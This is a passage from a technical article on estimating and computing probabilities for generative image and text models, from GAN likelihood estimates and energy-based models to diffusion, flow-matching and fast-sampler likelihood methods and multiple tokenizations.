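The image x has no influence on the distribution at β = 0, but as β rises to 1, the distribution gives more probability to noise vectors whose outputs resemble x. The algorithm draws z at random and gives it a weight of 1. Each time β rises by a small amount Δ, the algorithm multiplies the weight by p_σ(x|z)^Δ and then moves z a little, using a random step that leaves the new distribution unchanged. The final weight, averaged over many runs, equals p_σ(x).

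This takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues used 16 runs of 10,000 stages for each image, with ten gradient steps per stage. That is about 1.6 million forward and backward passes through the network, while generating an image takes only one forward pass.

The estimates were accurate for the blurred model. The logarithm of the average weight is very unlikely to exceed the true log-likelihood by much, so it works as a lower bound. For an image that the model produced, we also know a noise vector that led to it, and running the algorithm backwards from that vector gives an upper bound. The two bounds were less than 1 nat apart for five of the six networks that Wu and colleagues tested, and about 10 nats apart for the sixth, a GAN.

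The networks had learned to generate handwritten digits like those in MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images. The table gives average log-likelihoods on test images, in nats. These values can be positive because probability densities can exceed 1.

| Model | Noise values | Annealed importance sampling | Kernel density estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 10 | 329 | 260 |
| GAN | 50 | 627 | 300 |
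| Variational autoencoder | 10 | 705 | 409 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50 | 991 | 351 |

Kernel density estimation ranked the two autoencoders in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues also could not tell the two GANs' digits apart by eye, although the models' scores differed by almost 300 nats. The larger GAN scored about the same on training images as on test images, so it had not simply memorized its data.

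All these numbers also depend on σ, which is a parameter of the evaluation, not the GAN. Choosing the best σ for each validation image, instead of one value for all of them, raised the larger GAN's score by 79 nats.

*Flow-GAN* made it possible to compare such estimates with the exact density of the original, unblurred model. It used a normalizing flow as the generator and trained it in three ways: by maximum likelihood, against a discriminator, and with a mixture of both losses. Since the generator was invertible, the change-of-variables formula gave its exact density whatever the training method. These are the log-likelihoods on MNIST, again in nats:

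| Training | Exact | Annealed importance sampling | Kernel density estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3,288 | 2,584 | 167 |
| Against a discriminator | −26,350 | 2,916 | 3 |
| Both | 3,122 | 2,703 | 206 |

Annealed importance sampling ranked the model trained against a discriminator first, although it was actually last by almost 30,000 nats. This does not contradict the accuracy checks by Wu and colleagues, because they checked the blurred model. A little blur can change the density of the digits enormously while hardly changing how they look.

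The flow in this experiment had as many noise values as pixels, so its outputs could have spread over the whole space, but training against the discriminator squeezed them into a tiny volume. On average, the generator shrank volumes as much as scaling each of the 784 directions by a factor of about two billionths would, compared with about one two-hundredth after maximum-likelihood training. A real digit that lies just outside this thin region gets an extremely low density.

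On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained flow scored 8.53 bits per dimension, worse than the 8 bits of uniform guessing. Maximum-likelihood training achieved 3.54 bits but produced worse images.

### The discriminator as a density ratio

A discriminator offers a different kind of information about probabilities. Suppose half the images it sees come from a distribution with density p and half from a generator with density q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image x came from p is

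D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), and therefore p(x)/q(x) = D(x) / (1 − D(x)).

If the best possible discriminator gives an image an 80% probability of being real, the image is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as probable under the real distribution as under the generator. If the discriminator is not trained on equal numbers of real and generated images, the ratio has to be corrected for their proportions.

Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan call this learning by comparison. Estimating the ratio of two densities can be much easier than estimating either one, but the ratio alone does not give the GAN's density, because the density of real images is also unknown. For example, the discriminator of a perfectly trained GAN returns 1/2 for every image, which means only that the two distributions are equal.

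The ratio is more useful to a copier whose copy can compute probabilities. The copier trains a discriminator to separate the target's outputs from the copy's, then multiplies the copy's probability for an image by the ratio. If the copy assigns the image a log-probability of −9,000 bits and the discriminator returns 0.8, the estimate for the target is −8,998 bits. This works even if the target is a GAN that has no probabilities to reveal, provided one scores image files rather than continuous values. The average of log₂(D/(1 − D)) over the target's outputs also estimates the forward KL, using nothing but samples. (A discriminator can also help to train a copy, including a copy of a text model.)

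These estimates assume the best possible discriminator, and they become unreliable when the two sources are easy to tell apart. A discriminator output of 99.9% implies a ratio of about 1,000, or 10 bits. Two image models can easily differ by hundreds of bits on a single image, which is too much to estimate from a classifier that almost never makes a mistake. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* proves that a perfect discriminator always exists if the two sets of possible images are disjoint or lie on low-dimensional surfaces, as the outputs of most GANs do. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* adds that such a discriminator need not have learned anything about natural images, because it can label the low-dimensional surface of possible GAN outputs "fake" and everything else "real".

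Training against a discriminator also affects which mistakes a GAN makes. According to Li and Malik, the original GAN loss with an unlimited discriminator minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences of the data and model distributions from their midpoint. A popular variant of the loss comes close to minimizing reverse KL. Neither penalizes a missing mode as severely as forward KL does. Of 100 samples from the larger GAN of Wu and colleagues, 37 showed the digit 1 and only one showed the digit 2.

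Li and Malik proposed training a generator without a discriminator. Their method finds the generated image nearest to each training image and adjusts the generator to bring the two closer, so no training image is left out. They proved that under certain conditions this is equivalent to maximum likelihood, although the method doesn't compute a likelihood.

### A gap that no practical discriminator detects

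Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* that a copy's distribution can probably be far from the target's even when no discriminator of a practical size can separate their outputs. If an exponentially large discriminator couldn't separate them either, the two distributions would be close.

They measured closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance you have to move the outputs of one distribution to turn them into the outputs of the other. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when the distributions do not overlap. The theorem assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short string of random bits into a longer one that no polynomial-size circuit can tell from truly random bits. It is *local* if each output bit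 depends on only a fixed number of input bits, as in the OR-gate circuits of 1994. OR gates can be reconstructed from samples, but cryptographers believe that with other choices of gate, no efficient test can tell the outputs from random bits.

Under this assumption, for a wide range of target distributions, there is a generator with these properties:

- It is a network of constant depth and polynomial size that takes Gaussian noise as input.
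- Its Wasserstein distance from the target stays above a fixed positive amount, however large the problem becomes.
- No discriminator network of polynomial depth, size and Lipschitz constant can tell its outputs from the target's. (The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the discriminator's output can change as its input changes.)

The target must be the output of a simple network, and it must be *diverse*, meaning that no distribution concentrated on a limited number of points is close to it. The theorem applies to the true averages over both distributions, so more samples would not help the discriminator.

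For example, suppose the target is 1,000 fair coin flips, and the copy is a function that stretches 100 random bits into 1,000. The copy can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it misses almost all the strings the target produces, and the forward KL is infinite. But if the function is a good pseudorandom generator, every practical discriminator returns about 1/2, and an estimate of the forward KL based on its output would be close to zero.

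The theorem proves that such generators exist, but not that GAN training finds them. Chen, Li and colleagues also built one from Goldreich's well-known candidate for a local pseudorandom generator, and found that a discriminator trained in the usual way could not distinguish its outputs from random ones. They also show why proving this kind of result without a cryptographic assumption would be very hard. Even for much weaker discriminators, an explicit construction with a proof would settle long-standing questions about the power of small circuits.

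### Energies and the partition function

An energy-based model is a network that takes an output x and returns a single number, its energy E(x). The lower the energy, the more probable the output:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−E(x′)), summed over all possible outputs x′.

The number Z is called the partition function. For continuous outputs, the sum is an integral.

Suppose there are only three possible outputs, with energies 0, 1 and 2. Their unnormalized weights are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, which add up to Z = 1.503. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. To compare two outputs, one does not need Z, because it cancels:

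p(a)/p(b) = exp(E(b) − E(a)).

The first output is e¹ ≈ 2.72 times as probable as the second, whatever the energy of the third. A single energy doesn't determine a probability, since adding 5 to all three energies would leave the probabilities unchanged.

The sum for Z quickly becomes too long to compute. A picture with 10 × 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that evaluated a billion energies per second would need 40 trillion years, almost 3,000 times the age of the universe. Some special energies make Z easier to compute. If the energy is a sum of separate terms, one for each pixel, Z is a product of 100 easy sums. An autoregressive model can be seen as another special case, with −log p(x) as its energy and Z = 1 by construction. A general network that processes the whole picture at once has no such shortcut.

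Annealed importance sampling can also estimate Z, and researchers used it to do this for early neural networks before applying it to GANs. It starts with a simple distribution whose partition function is known and gradually changes it into the model's distribution. The computation required and the risk of error are similar.

If a service returned energies along with its outputs, a copier could calculate the ratio of the target's probabilities for two outputs and train a copy to match these ratios. The copier would still not know the target's entropy, which is the average energy plus log Z. In the three-output example, the entropy is 0.42 + 0.41 = 0.83 nats. If the model takes prompts, each prompt has its own Z, so the copier also could not compare energies across prompts.

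### Sampling by small random steps

Energy-based models have no direct way to sample, so they usually rely on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from some initial point and makes many small random changes to it. People sometimes group them with GANs and diffusion models as models that sample well but cannot compute likelihoods, which is misleading about how well energy-based models sample.

The Metropolis algorithm proposes a change from x to x′. It always accepts the change if it lowers the energy, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(E(x) − E(x′)). In the three-output example, a proposed move from energy 0 to energy 1 is accepted 36.8% of the time, and a proposed move back is always accepted. In the long run, the chain spends 66.5% of its time at the first output and 24.5% at the second. Since 0.665 × 0.368 = 0.245, moves in the two directions balance. The chain therefore visits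 each output with the right frequency without computing Z.

For images, most models use Langevin dynamics, which moves all pixels at once:

x_next = x − η·∇E(x) + √(2η)·ε.

Here η is a small step size and ε is Gaussian noise drawn anew at each step. The steps drift towards lower energy, while the noise keeps the chain from settling at a minimum.

Both methods give correct samples only in the limit of very long chains, and Langevin dynamics also requires the step size to shrink to zero. High energy barriers between modes make the required chains longer. If the only way from pictures of cats to pictures of ships were a single uphill move of 20 units of energy, the Metropolis algorithm would accept that move about once in 500 million attempts.

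Training also takes a lot of computation because each step needs new samples. To raise the likelihood of the training images, one lowers their energy and raises the energy of images drawn from the model. *Learning Multimodal Energy-Based Model with Multimodal Variational Auto-Encoder via MCMC Revision* (2026) found that using 60 Langevin steps instead of 10 improved FID on photographs of birds but doubled the computation needed for training.

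Practical models therefore stop the chain early. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) runs a Transformer on the compressed latents of an autoencoder and sums energies from several of its layers. It samples with a fixed number of Langevin steps from a fixed starting distribution, and tunes the step size and the amount of noise separately. The paper calls this sampler "efficient but biased". The sampler is in effect an implicit model, because the energy describes the distribution that an endless chain would reach, which may differ from the distribution of the generated images.

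On CIFAR-10, the model in *Learning Latent Energy-Based Models via Interacting Particle Langevin Dynamics* (2025) had an FID of 75.13, much worse than the 2.20 of a diffusion-type model from 2021 in the same comparison. The paper does not aim to compete with diffusion models, so its score understates what energy-based models can do.

*Equilibrium Matching* (2025) did much better. In class-conditional generation of ImageNet images at 256 × 256 pixels, its largest model had a better FID than a comparable flow-matching model throughout training. The model learns the gradient of an energy function without computing the energy explicitly, and generates images by gradient descent. It works with a wide range of step sizes and can use more steps for some images than for others. But gradient descent ends near points of low energy, and nothing makes it visit each region in proportion to exp(−E), so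 good images from such a model are not evidence that its energies would give the right probabilities for them.

### Learning the slopes and recovering the heights

Score matching trains an energy-based model without drawing samples from it. The *score* is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that Z is the same for every x, so its gradient is zero and the score is −∇E(x). Training can therefore fit the gradient of the energy to the data and ignore Z. The usual method adds noise to images and trains the network to remove it, which is also how diffusion models learn.

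This method can learn the correct slopes and still give incorrect relative probabilities. Suppose 90% of the training images belong to one cluster and 10% to another, far away, with nothing in between. Multiplying the density around a cluster by a constant does not change the slope of its logarithm, so the slopes near each cluster are the same whether the shares are 90% and 10% or 50% and 50%. A network trained on slopes therefore learns the shape of each cluster but not its share. It can compare two images from the same cluster, but it can give an arbitrary answer for images from different clusters.

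Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, demonstrated this failure on a mixture of two normal distributions in 1,000 dimensions and proposed a remedy. Their network takes a noisy image y and the variance t of the noise, and returns an energy U(y, t). Training fits two derivatives of this energy. One is the slope with respect to the image, as in a diffusion model. The other is the rate at which the energy changes with the noise level, for which there is also a formula:

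∂U/∂t = the average of d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²), over the clean images x that could have led to y,

where d is the number of values in the image.

As the noise increases, separate clusters spread out and merge, and at that point their shares do affect the slopes. The second derivative carries this information back to the clean images. It also makes it possible to normalize the energy without computing the intractable sum. With enough noise, any collection of images is close to a normal distribution, whose normalizing constant is known. Guth and colleagues set the constant at the highest noise level. Adding noise moves probability around without creating or destroying any, so the same constant applies at every other level, including zero noise.

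After training, one evaluation of the energy network gives the log-probability of an image. Scoring 50,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels took 12 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, while an ordinary diffusion-type network needed at least 3 hours and 20 minutes, about a thousand times as long. Training the energy network took 120 hours, compared with 32 for the ordinary one. It removed noise about as well as the ordinary network, so learning to compute probabilities did not make it worse at generating images. It still has to remove noise in many steps to generate an image.

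Its score on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels was 3.36 bits per dimension, compared with 2.99 for TarFlow. The comparison is rough, since Guth and colleagues estimate that differences in data and method can shift such scores by half a bit or more. Their model is only approximately normalized, so its score is neither an upper nor a lower bound. They have no proof that a network that does well in training has learned accurate energies.

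To check the probabilities of individual images, they trained two networks on separate halves of the data. With 10 or 100 training images each, the two networks gave the same image very different probabilities, but with 100,000 each they almost agreed. This agreement rules out large errors that depend on the choice of training images, though both networks could still share a bias.

The most probable image in the test set was about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the least probable one. Simple pictures on blank backgrounds again scored highest, and dense textures lowest. Textured photographs are still common, because there are vastly more possible textures than blank backgrounds. A low probability for one image therefore does not mean that images of its kind are rare.

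Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, extended the method to image restoration, such as removing blur or filling in missing areas. To identify which of several kinds of blur affected a photograph, they compare the blurred photograph's probability under each. This requires normalization, because each kind of blur has its own partition function and unnormalized energies would not be comparable. They also use energies to correct the sampler. After a step, a Metropolis-style test accepts or rejects the change, which removes the bias from finite step sizes. A network that learns only slopes does not directly provide the energy differences this test needs.

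A copier could train such a model on a target's images and get a copy that scores an image in one evaluation and generates images the way a diffusion model does. The agreement test suggests that about 100,000 outputs could be enough for stable scores at 64 × 64 pixels, at least if the target's images are no more varied than ImageNet's. But the scores would not exactly match the probabilities with which the copy generates images, because that would require the network to be perfectly consistent across noise levels. Guth and colleagues also warn that training does not control the energy of images unlike the training data, so the copy's scores would be least reliable for images that the target hardly ever produces.

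## Diffusion and flow-matching models: probabilities at a high price

Diffusion and flow-matching models turn noise into an image in many small steps. Unlike GANs, they have a usable formula for the density of a given image, but evaluating it usually takes more computation than drawing a new image. Faster versions that draw an image in one or a few steps usually don't have such a formula.

### Noise, velocity and the score

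Training starts by spoiling real images. Flow matching takes an image x and a vector z of standard normal noise and mixes them:

y = (1 − t)·z + t·x,

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image). As t rises, y moves in a straight line from z to x with velocity x − z. The network sees only y and t and learns to predict this velocity. Since many pairs of noise and image can produce the same y, the best prediction is an average:

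v(y, t) = the average of x − z over all pairs that give y at time t.

Suppose an image has a single pixel, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. At t = 0.5, the value y = 0.5 could come from x = 1 and noise z = 0, with velocity 1, or from x = −1 and z = 2, with velocity −3. Noise of 0 is about 7.4 times as probable as noise of 2, so the first case has probability 88% and the second 12%, and the average velocity is about 0.52.

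To generate an image, the model draws pure noise and follows the velocity field, repeatedly moving y by v(y, t) times a small time step. In *A Long-Short Flow-Map Perspective for Drifting Models*, Li and Zhu (2026) give the equation behind this method, which implies that if every point moves at the average velocity, the points have the right distribution at every t. They also note that for a finite training set the best velocity has an explicit formula, a weighted average over the training images. A network that matched this formula perfectly would generate only training images, so a useful model has to smooth the formula out.

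Diffusion models usually learn the score of the noisy images, ∇log p_t(y), where p_t is their density at time t. For the mixture above, the score is minus the average noise z behind y, divided by 1 − t. A network that can estimate the noise in an image, and so remove it, therefore also knows the score. OuYang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps*, give the conversion to a velocity:

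v(y, t) = y/t + ((1 − t)/t) · ∇log p_t(y).

In the one-pixel example, the average noise is 0.24 and the score is −0.48, so the velocity is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, as before. The two kinds of network hold the same information, and the methods for computing likelihoods apply to both.

### A bound summed over steps

The original diffusion models generate images in random steps. At each step, the network proposes a slightly cleaner image and the sampler adds a little fresh noise. Many sequences of noisy images can end in the same picture x, and the density of x is the total over all of them, which nobody can compute directly.

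One can instead spoil x step by step, which gives a sequence y₁, …, y_N that ends in almost pure noise. Write q for the density of each spoiling step, which is known, and p for the density the model gives to the reverse step. The ratio

R = p(y_N) · p(y_{N−1}|y_N) · … · p(x|y₁) / [q(y₁|x) · … · q(y_N|y_{N−1})]

compares how readily the model would produce this sequence with how readily the spoiling process does. Averaged over all ways of spoiling x, R equals p(x). But R varies so much that in practice one averages its logarithm, and the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. If R were 0.1 half of the time and 0.3 otherwise, for example, the true log-density would be ln 0.2 = −1.61, while the average of the logarithms would be −1.75. The result is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, called the variational bound.

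*Augmented Normalizing Flows* (Huang, Dinh and Courville, 2020) shows that the gap for models with hidden noise is the KL divergence between the distribution used to draw the noise and the distribution the model implies for that noise given x. In the paper's model, a flow with extra noise variables, the gap was only about 0.01 bits per dimension, but estimating it required 1,000 random draws per colour image.

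The logarithm of R is a sum with one term per step, and each term takes a network evaluation, so a model with 1,000 steps needs 1,000 evaluations to score an image. Estimating the average over a large collection takes much less computation per image, because one can pick a single random step for each image and multiply its term by the number of steps. The errors average out over thousands of images. Training uses the same shortcut.

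Qian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models*, stress that learning the score in the usual way improves only a bound of this kind, not the likelihood itself. They approximate each reverse step with a normal distribution whose mean depends on the score and whose covariance depends on the score's derivatives. A second network learns these derivatives. The approximation improves as the steps get smaller, and training with it targets the likelihood more directly.

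### The probability-flow equation

A diffusion model can also generate without random steps, by converting its score into a velocity and following that. Each image then comes from exactly one noise vector, as in a normalizing flow, and the change-of-variables formula has a continuous version:

log p(x) = log p₀(z) − ∫₀¹ div v(y_t, t) dt.

Here y_t is the path from the noise z to the image x, and p₀ is the density of the noise. The divergence, div v, is the sum of the derivatives ∂vᵢ/∂yᵢ over all the values in the image. It measures how fast the flow spreads neighbouring points apart, which lowers the probability density around them.

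If each data point is a single value and the velocity is v = 0.693·y at all times, every point doubles its distance from zero between t = 0 and t = 1, so x = 2 comes from z = 1. The divergence is 0.693 along the whole path. Since log p₀(1) = −1.419, the log-density at x = 2 is −1.419 − 0.693 = −2.112, or a density of 0.121. The flow x = 2z would give the same answer.

To compute the probability of a given image, one starts from the image at t = 1 and follows the velocity backwards to its noise vector, adding up the divergence along the way. For an image the model is generating, one can add up the divergence during sampling, which already follows this path in the forward direction.

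The formula is exact for the learned velocity field if the integration is exact and the sampler takes no random steps. The network's score is always slightly wrong, so a sampler that takes random steps has a somewhat different distribution. Many image models run on compressed latents, and for these the formula gives the density of the latents, not of the decoded picture.

### What the integral costs

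At each time step, the divergence has one term for each value in the image, and each term needs its own pass through the network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 1,024 time steps require about 3.1 million passes.

Hutchinson's estimator avoids this. It draws a random vector ε, whose entries are for example 1 or −1 with equal probability, and computes εᵀJε, where J is the matrix of all the derivatives of v. Software can compute Jε for about the price of an ordinary pass, without writing out J. Averaged over ε, the result equals the divergence. For example, let

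J = [1 2; 0 3],

with rows separated by a semicolon. The divergence is 1 + 3 = 4. The vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give 6, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give 2, so the average is 4, although no single draw is right. The error comes from the entries off the diagonal, and a large image has a great many of them.

The noise matters little for a benchmark score averaged over 10,000 images, but more for a single image. According to OuYang and colleagues, keeping the precision constant may require computation that grows with the square of the number of values. The noise can ruin results in molecular science, where researchers use a generative model to propose arrangements of atoms and then weight each one by exp(−energy)/p(x). An error of 1 nat in log p(x) changes the weight by a factor of 2.7. In *FALCON*, Rehman, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025) report that random estimators are too inaccurate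 for this work. Computing the full divergence instead takes thousands of evaluations per sample, which had limited such models to 2.3 million parameters.

The time steps also introduce error. Ai and colleagues say an accurate likelihood takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations, and their CIFAR-10 measurements show how quickly accuracy falls with fewer. Their flow-matching model scored 3.12 bits per dimension with 1,024 steps of the simplest kind, but −9.93 with 8 steps and −111.19 with one. A correct score for image files cannot be negative, since that would mean a probability above 1.

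The error relative to 3.12 is about 114 bits per dimension with one step, 56 with two, 27 with four and 13 with eight. It roughly halves each time the number of steps doubles, so reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,000 steps. The error probably comes from the last stretch before the clean image, where the flow squeezes its points into a very thin region and the divergence is extremely negative. A coarse step applies this value to a large part of the path. Better integration methods need fewer steps, as Esfandiari and colleagues measured, but according to Ai and colleagues, even these methods are far off with ten evaluations or fewer.

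### How fast generators lose the likelihood

Sampling was once just as slow, and researchers solved that problem by training networks to skip steps. Most of these methods learn a *flow map*, which takes a noisy image at time t and returns the point that the flow would reach by a later time s:

y_s = y_t + (s − t)·u(y_t, t, s),

where u is the average velocity over the interval. A network that learns u for the whole interval from 0 to 1 can draw an image in a single evaluation. Consistency models, shortcut models and MeanFlow are well-known examples. Some methods distil an existing multi-step model, the teacher, into a faster student, while others train the fast model directly.

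Another popular method, adversarial diffusion distillation, trains the student partly against a discriminator, as in a GAN. Stability AI used it for SDXL Turbo in 2023, and Black Forest Labs used a related method for FLUX.1 schnell, which generates an image in one to four steps.

For a perfect flow map, the density would follow from the ordinary change-of-variables formula. Rehman and colleagues explain why this fails in practice. A trained flow map is only approximately right and may not be invertible, so several noise vectors may lead to the same image, as in a GAN. Even for an invertible map, computing the density requires the full matrix of derivatives, which takes roughly one evaluation per value in the image, and then its determinant. The density is even harder to compute for samplers that add fresh noise between their few steps, because many sequences of noise can lead to the same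 image.

A one-step student is therefore an implicit model, much like a GAN generator. Its owner may still have the multi-step teacher and could compute an image's likelihood under it, but the student's images follow a different distribution. The same problem arises with a flow map that can also return the velocity at a single moment. Integrating that velocity over hundreds of steps gives the density of a slow sampler, not of the fast one in use.

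For molecules, Rehman and colleagues make the likelihood computable again by adding a penalty to the training. The network jumps forward and then back, and the penalty grows with the distance between where it ends up and where it started, which pushes the map towards being invertible. Their model, FALCON, can then compute the determinant exactly, and it is about a hundred times as fast as a comparable model that integrates over many steps. However, the molecules tested have between 66 and 189 coordinates, and the determinant would take far more computation for the 12,288 values of a 64 × 64 colour image.

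### F2D2: learning to skip steps for the likelihood too

In December 2025, Ai and colleagues introduced a different remedy, fast flow joint distillation, or F2D2. The position and the log-density both change along the same path, so a network that learns to skip ahead in one can learn to skip ahead in the other. F2D2 adds a second output, D, which predicts the average of −div v over the interval:

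log p_s(y_s) = log p_t(y_t) + (s − t)·D(y_t, t, s).

In the doubling example, a perfect network would return u = 1 and D = −0.693 for z = 1. One evaluation would then give both the output, 2, and its log-density, −2.112.

Training imposes two conditions on D. Over a very short interval, D must match the divergence, which Hutchinson's estimator approximates. Over a longer interval, D must be consistent with itself. In the shortcut version, for example, the prediction for the whole interval must equal the average of the predictions for its two halves. The noisy estimator is used only during training, where its errors average out over many examples, and is no longer needed for scoring.

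The table gives the scores on CIFAR-10 in bits per dimension. The correct value is close to 3.12, the score of the flow-matching model with 1,024 steps, so a lower score is not better here. The last column gives the FID of images drawn with 8 steps.

| Model | 8 steps | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step | FID, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | −9.93 | −24.01 | −52.85 | −111.19 | 20.63 |
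| MeanFlow | −9.00 | −21.26 | −46.63 | −97.59 | 4.34 |
| Shortcut with F2D2 | 3.07 | 3.26 | 2.73 | 0.20 | 8.78 |
| Distilled shortcut with F2D2 | 3.12 | 2.87 | 2.38 | 1.62 | 5.68 |
| MeanFlow with F2D2 | 2.38 | 1.34 | 1.63 | 3.51 | 3.78 |

F2D2 turns impossible scores into plausible ones, and the distilled shortcut model matches the reference score of 3.12 bits per dimension exactly with 8 steps. The MeanFlow version makes the best pictures, but its likelihoods are much less reliable. With 8 steps it scores 2.38, which is 0.74 bits per dimension below the reference, or about 2,270 bits for a whole image. If that score were accurate, it would beat the 2.64 of VDM, a diffusion model designed for likelihood. More steps do not reliably reduce the error, since this model comes closest to the reference with a single step.

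The exact match is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ai and colleagues stopped training the shortcut models when the score reached the calibrated value, so the match is partly due to when they stopped. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, where the reference is 3.34, the distilled shortcut model scored 3.51 with eight steps, 3.94 with four and 1.54 with one.

Part of the error may come from running the models backwards. The shortcut and MeanFlow models learned only to move from noise towards images, but computing an image's probability requires moving from the image towards noise. Ai and colleagues approximated a backward step by reversing the sign of the forward one, which works only for fairly small steps. On CelebA face photographs, a version trained in both directions stayed within 0.11 bits per dimension of its reference at every number of steps.

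An average can be accurate even when the errors on individual images are large. OuYang and colleagues compared F2D2 with the 1,024-step model image by image on CelebA. With 4 steps, both averaged 1.75 bits per dimension, but F2D2's typical error on a single image was 0.24 bits per dimension, or about 2,900 bits for a 64 × 64 picture. With one step, the typical error rose to 0.53 bits per dimension.

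Their own method, SCALLOP, keeps the flow map but trains D without Hutchinson's estimator. Given the clean image and the noise behind a training example, the network can learn from a simple formula whose average is the divergence. SCALLOP also predicts a separate contribution for every value in the image and adds them up, which gives the network more to learn from than a single total. The error per image fell to 0.12 bits per dimension with four steps and 0.17 with one. This is a clear improvement, but 0.12 bits per dimension is still almost 1,500 bits per image. OuYang and colleagues bound some of their method's errors, but not those that come from skipping steps.

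All of these figures measure agreement with the slow model. The network's second output predicts how the slow model's density changes, and it need not equal the density of the images that the fast model actually draws. The resulting probabilities also need not add up to 1.

The predictions can still be useful. Ai and colleagues used the likelihood to adjust the initial noise before sampling, and a 2-step MeanFlow model then had a lower FID on CIFAR-10 than a flow-matching model of the same size with 1,024 steps. But the adjustment changes the distribution of the images again, so the likelihood used to make it no longer describes the resulting images.

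### The claim that exact likelihood is #P-hard

*Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the much stronger claim, in a theorem in its appendix, that computing the exact log-likelihood of a flow-matching model is #P-hard in the number of dimensions. That would put this problem in the same class as finding the probability of an output of the OR-gate circuits.

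The proof is a sketch of a few lines. It rests on a claimed equivalence between the problem and computing the permanent of a matrix, which is like a determinant with all the minus signs changed to plus signs. Computing permanents is indeed #P-hard, but the proof relies on *Augmented Normalizing Flows* for the equivalence. In that paper, Huang and colleagues prove that their models can approximate a wide range of distributions, but they don't discuss permanents. The rest of the sketch is the observation that the KL divergence involves an integral over a high-dimensional space. This explains why adding up the values on a fine grid would be hopeless, but it doesn't prove that every method must fail.

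According to a later theorem in the same appendix, computing the divergence is #P-hard, although the appendix has already shown that it takes about d² operations for d values. For an image with a million values, that is a trillion operations, which is a lot of computation, but the number grows only polynomially with d. If a problem that can be solved in polynomial time were #P-hard, every problem in #P could be solved in polynomial time, which contradicts the theorem's own assumption.

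The claim about the likelihood is therefore unproved, though it could be true. Someone might be able to design a velocity field with paths so intricate that following them exactly amounts to solving a hard counting problem. The argument for OR gates doesn't carry over directly, because it relied on many inputs producing the same output, and in a flow each output comes from only one input.

Even a correct proof would concern exact values and the worst possible network. In practice, people approximate. If the velocity field is smooth, smaller time steps bring the integral as close to the true value as one likes, and more random vectors reduce the noise in Hutchinson's estimator. To find out how many steps a particular network needs, one can halve the step size and check whether the result changes. Fan and colleagues wanted to show that likelihoods are impractical for fine-tuning large image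 models, and the amount of computation they ordinarily require is enough to show that.

### Who can compute the probability

A multi-step diffusion or flow-matching model is an evaluator for anyone who has the weights and can run a few hundred network evaluations per image. This includes the public if the developer has released the weights. Fan and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on a single graphics processor.

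A closed service accepts a prompt and returns only a finished picture. Its customers therefore cannot compute the picture's probability by integrating the divergence, which would require the model's velocity at hundreds of noisy intermediate images. For the same reason, they cannot use methods that train a copy on the target's score.

The owner of a slow model could attach a log-density to each picture by summing the divergence during sampling. With Hutchinson's estimator, this would roughly double or triple the computation per step. The result would be noisy, and also inaccurate if the service used only 20 or 30 coarse steps, which can be enough for a good picture but not for the integral. The owner of a one-step model could attach log-densities only by training an extra output like that of F2D2, whose errors can reach thousands of bits per image.

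Someone who trains a diffusion model on the target's pictures can track the copy's progress without computing an accurate score for each picture. Estimating the variational bound at one random noise level per picture gives the average over 10,000 held-out pictures with 10,000 network evaluations. Scoring the same pictures individually would take 2 million or more.

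## When the probability of the finished output is out of reach

An autoregressive model computes the exact probability of a sequence of tokens, but its users receive text, pictures or sound made from those tokens. If several token sequences lead to the same output, the probability of that output is the sum of their probabilities. A service may also generate hidden reasoning before it answers, decode tokens into pixels, or adjust the probabilities before it samples. As a result, nobody may be able to compute the probability of a service's output, even when the model inside it has exact likelihoods.

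### One text, many tokenizations

*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses an example vocabulary with the tokens a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. A model can write the word "cab" as a single token, or as ca + b, c + ab, or c + a + b. If these four sequences have probabilities of 0.020, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.001, the probability of the word is their sum, 0.025.

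Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order of priority. It always splits a given text the same way, called the *canonical* tokenization, and training normally uses only this one. When the model generates text, however, it can draw a different token sequence that spells the same text. Software that scores a text normally adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the canonical sequence and leaves out the other sequences.

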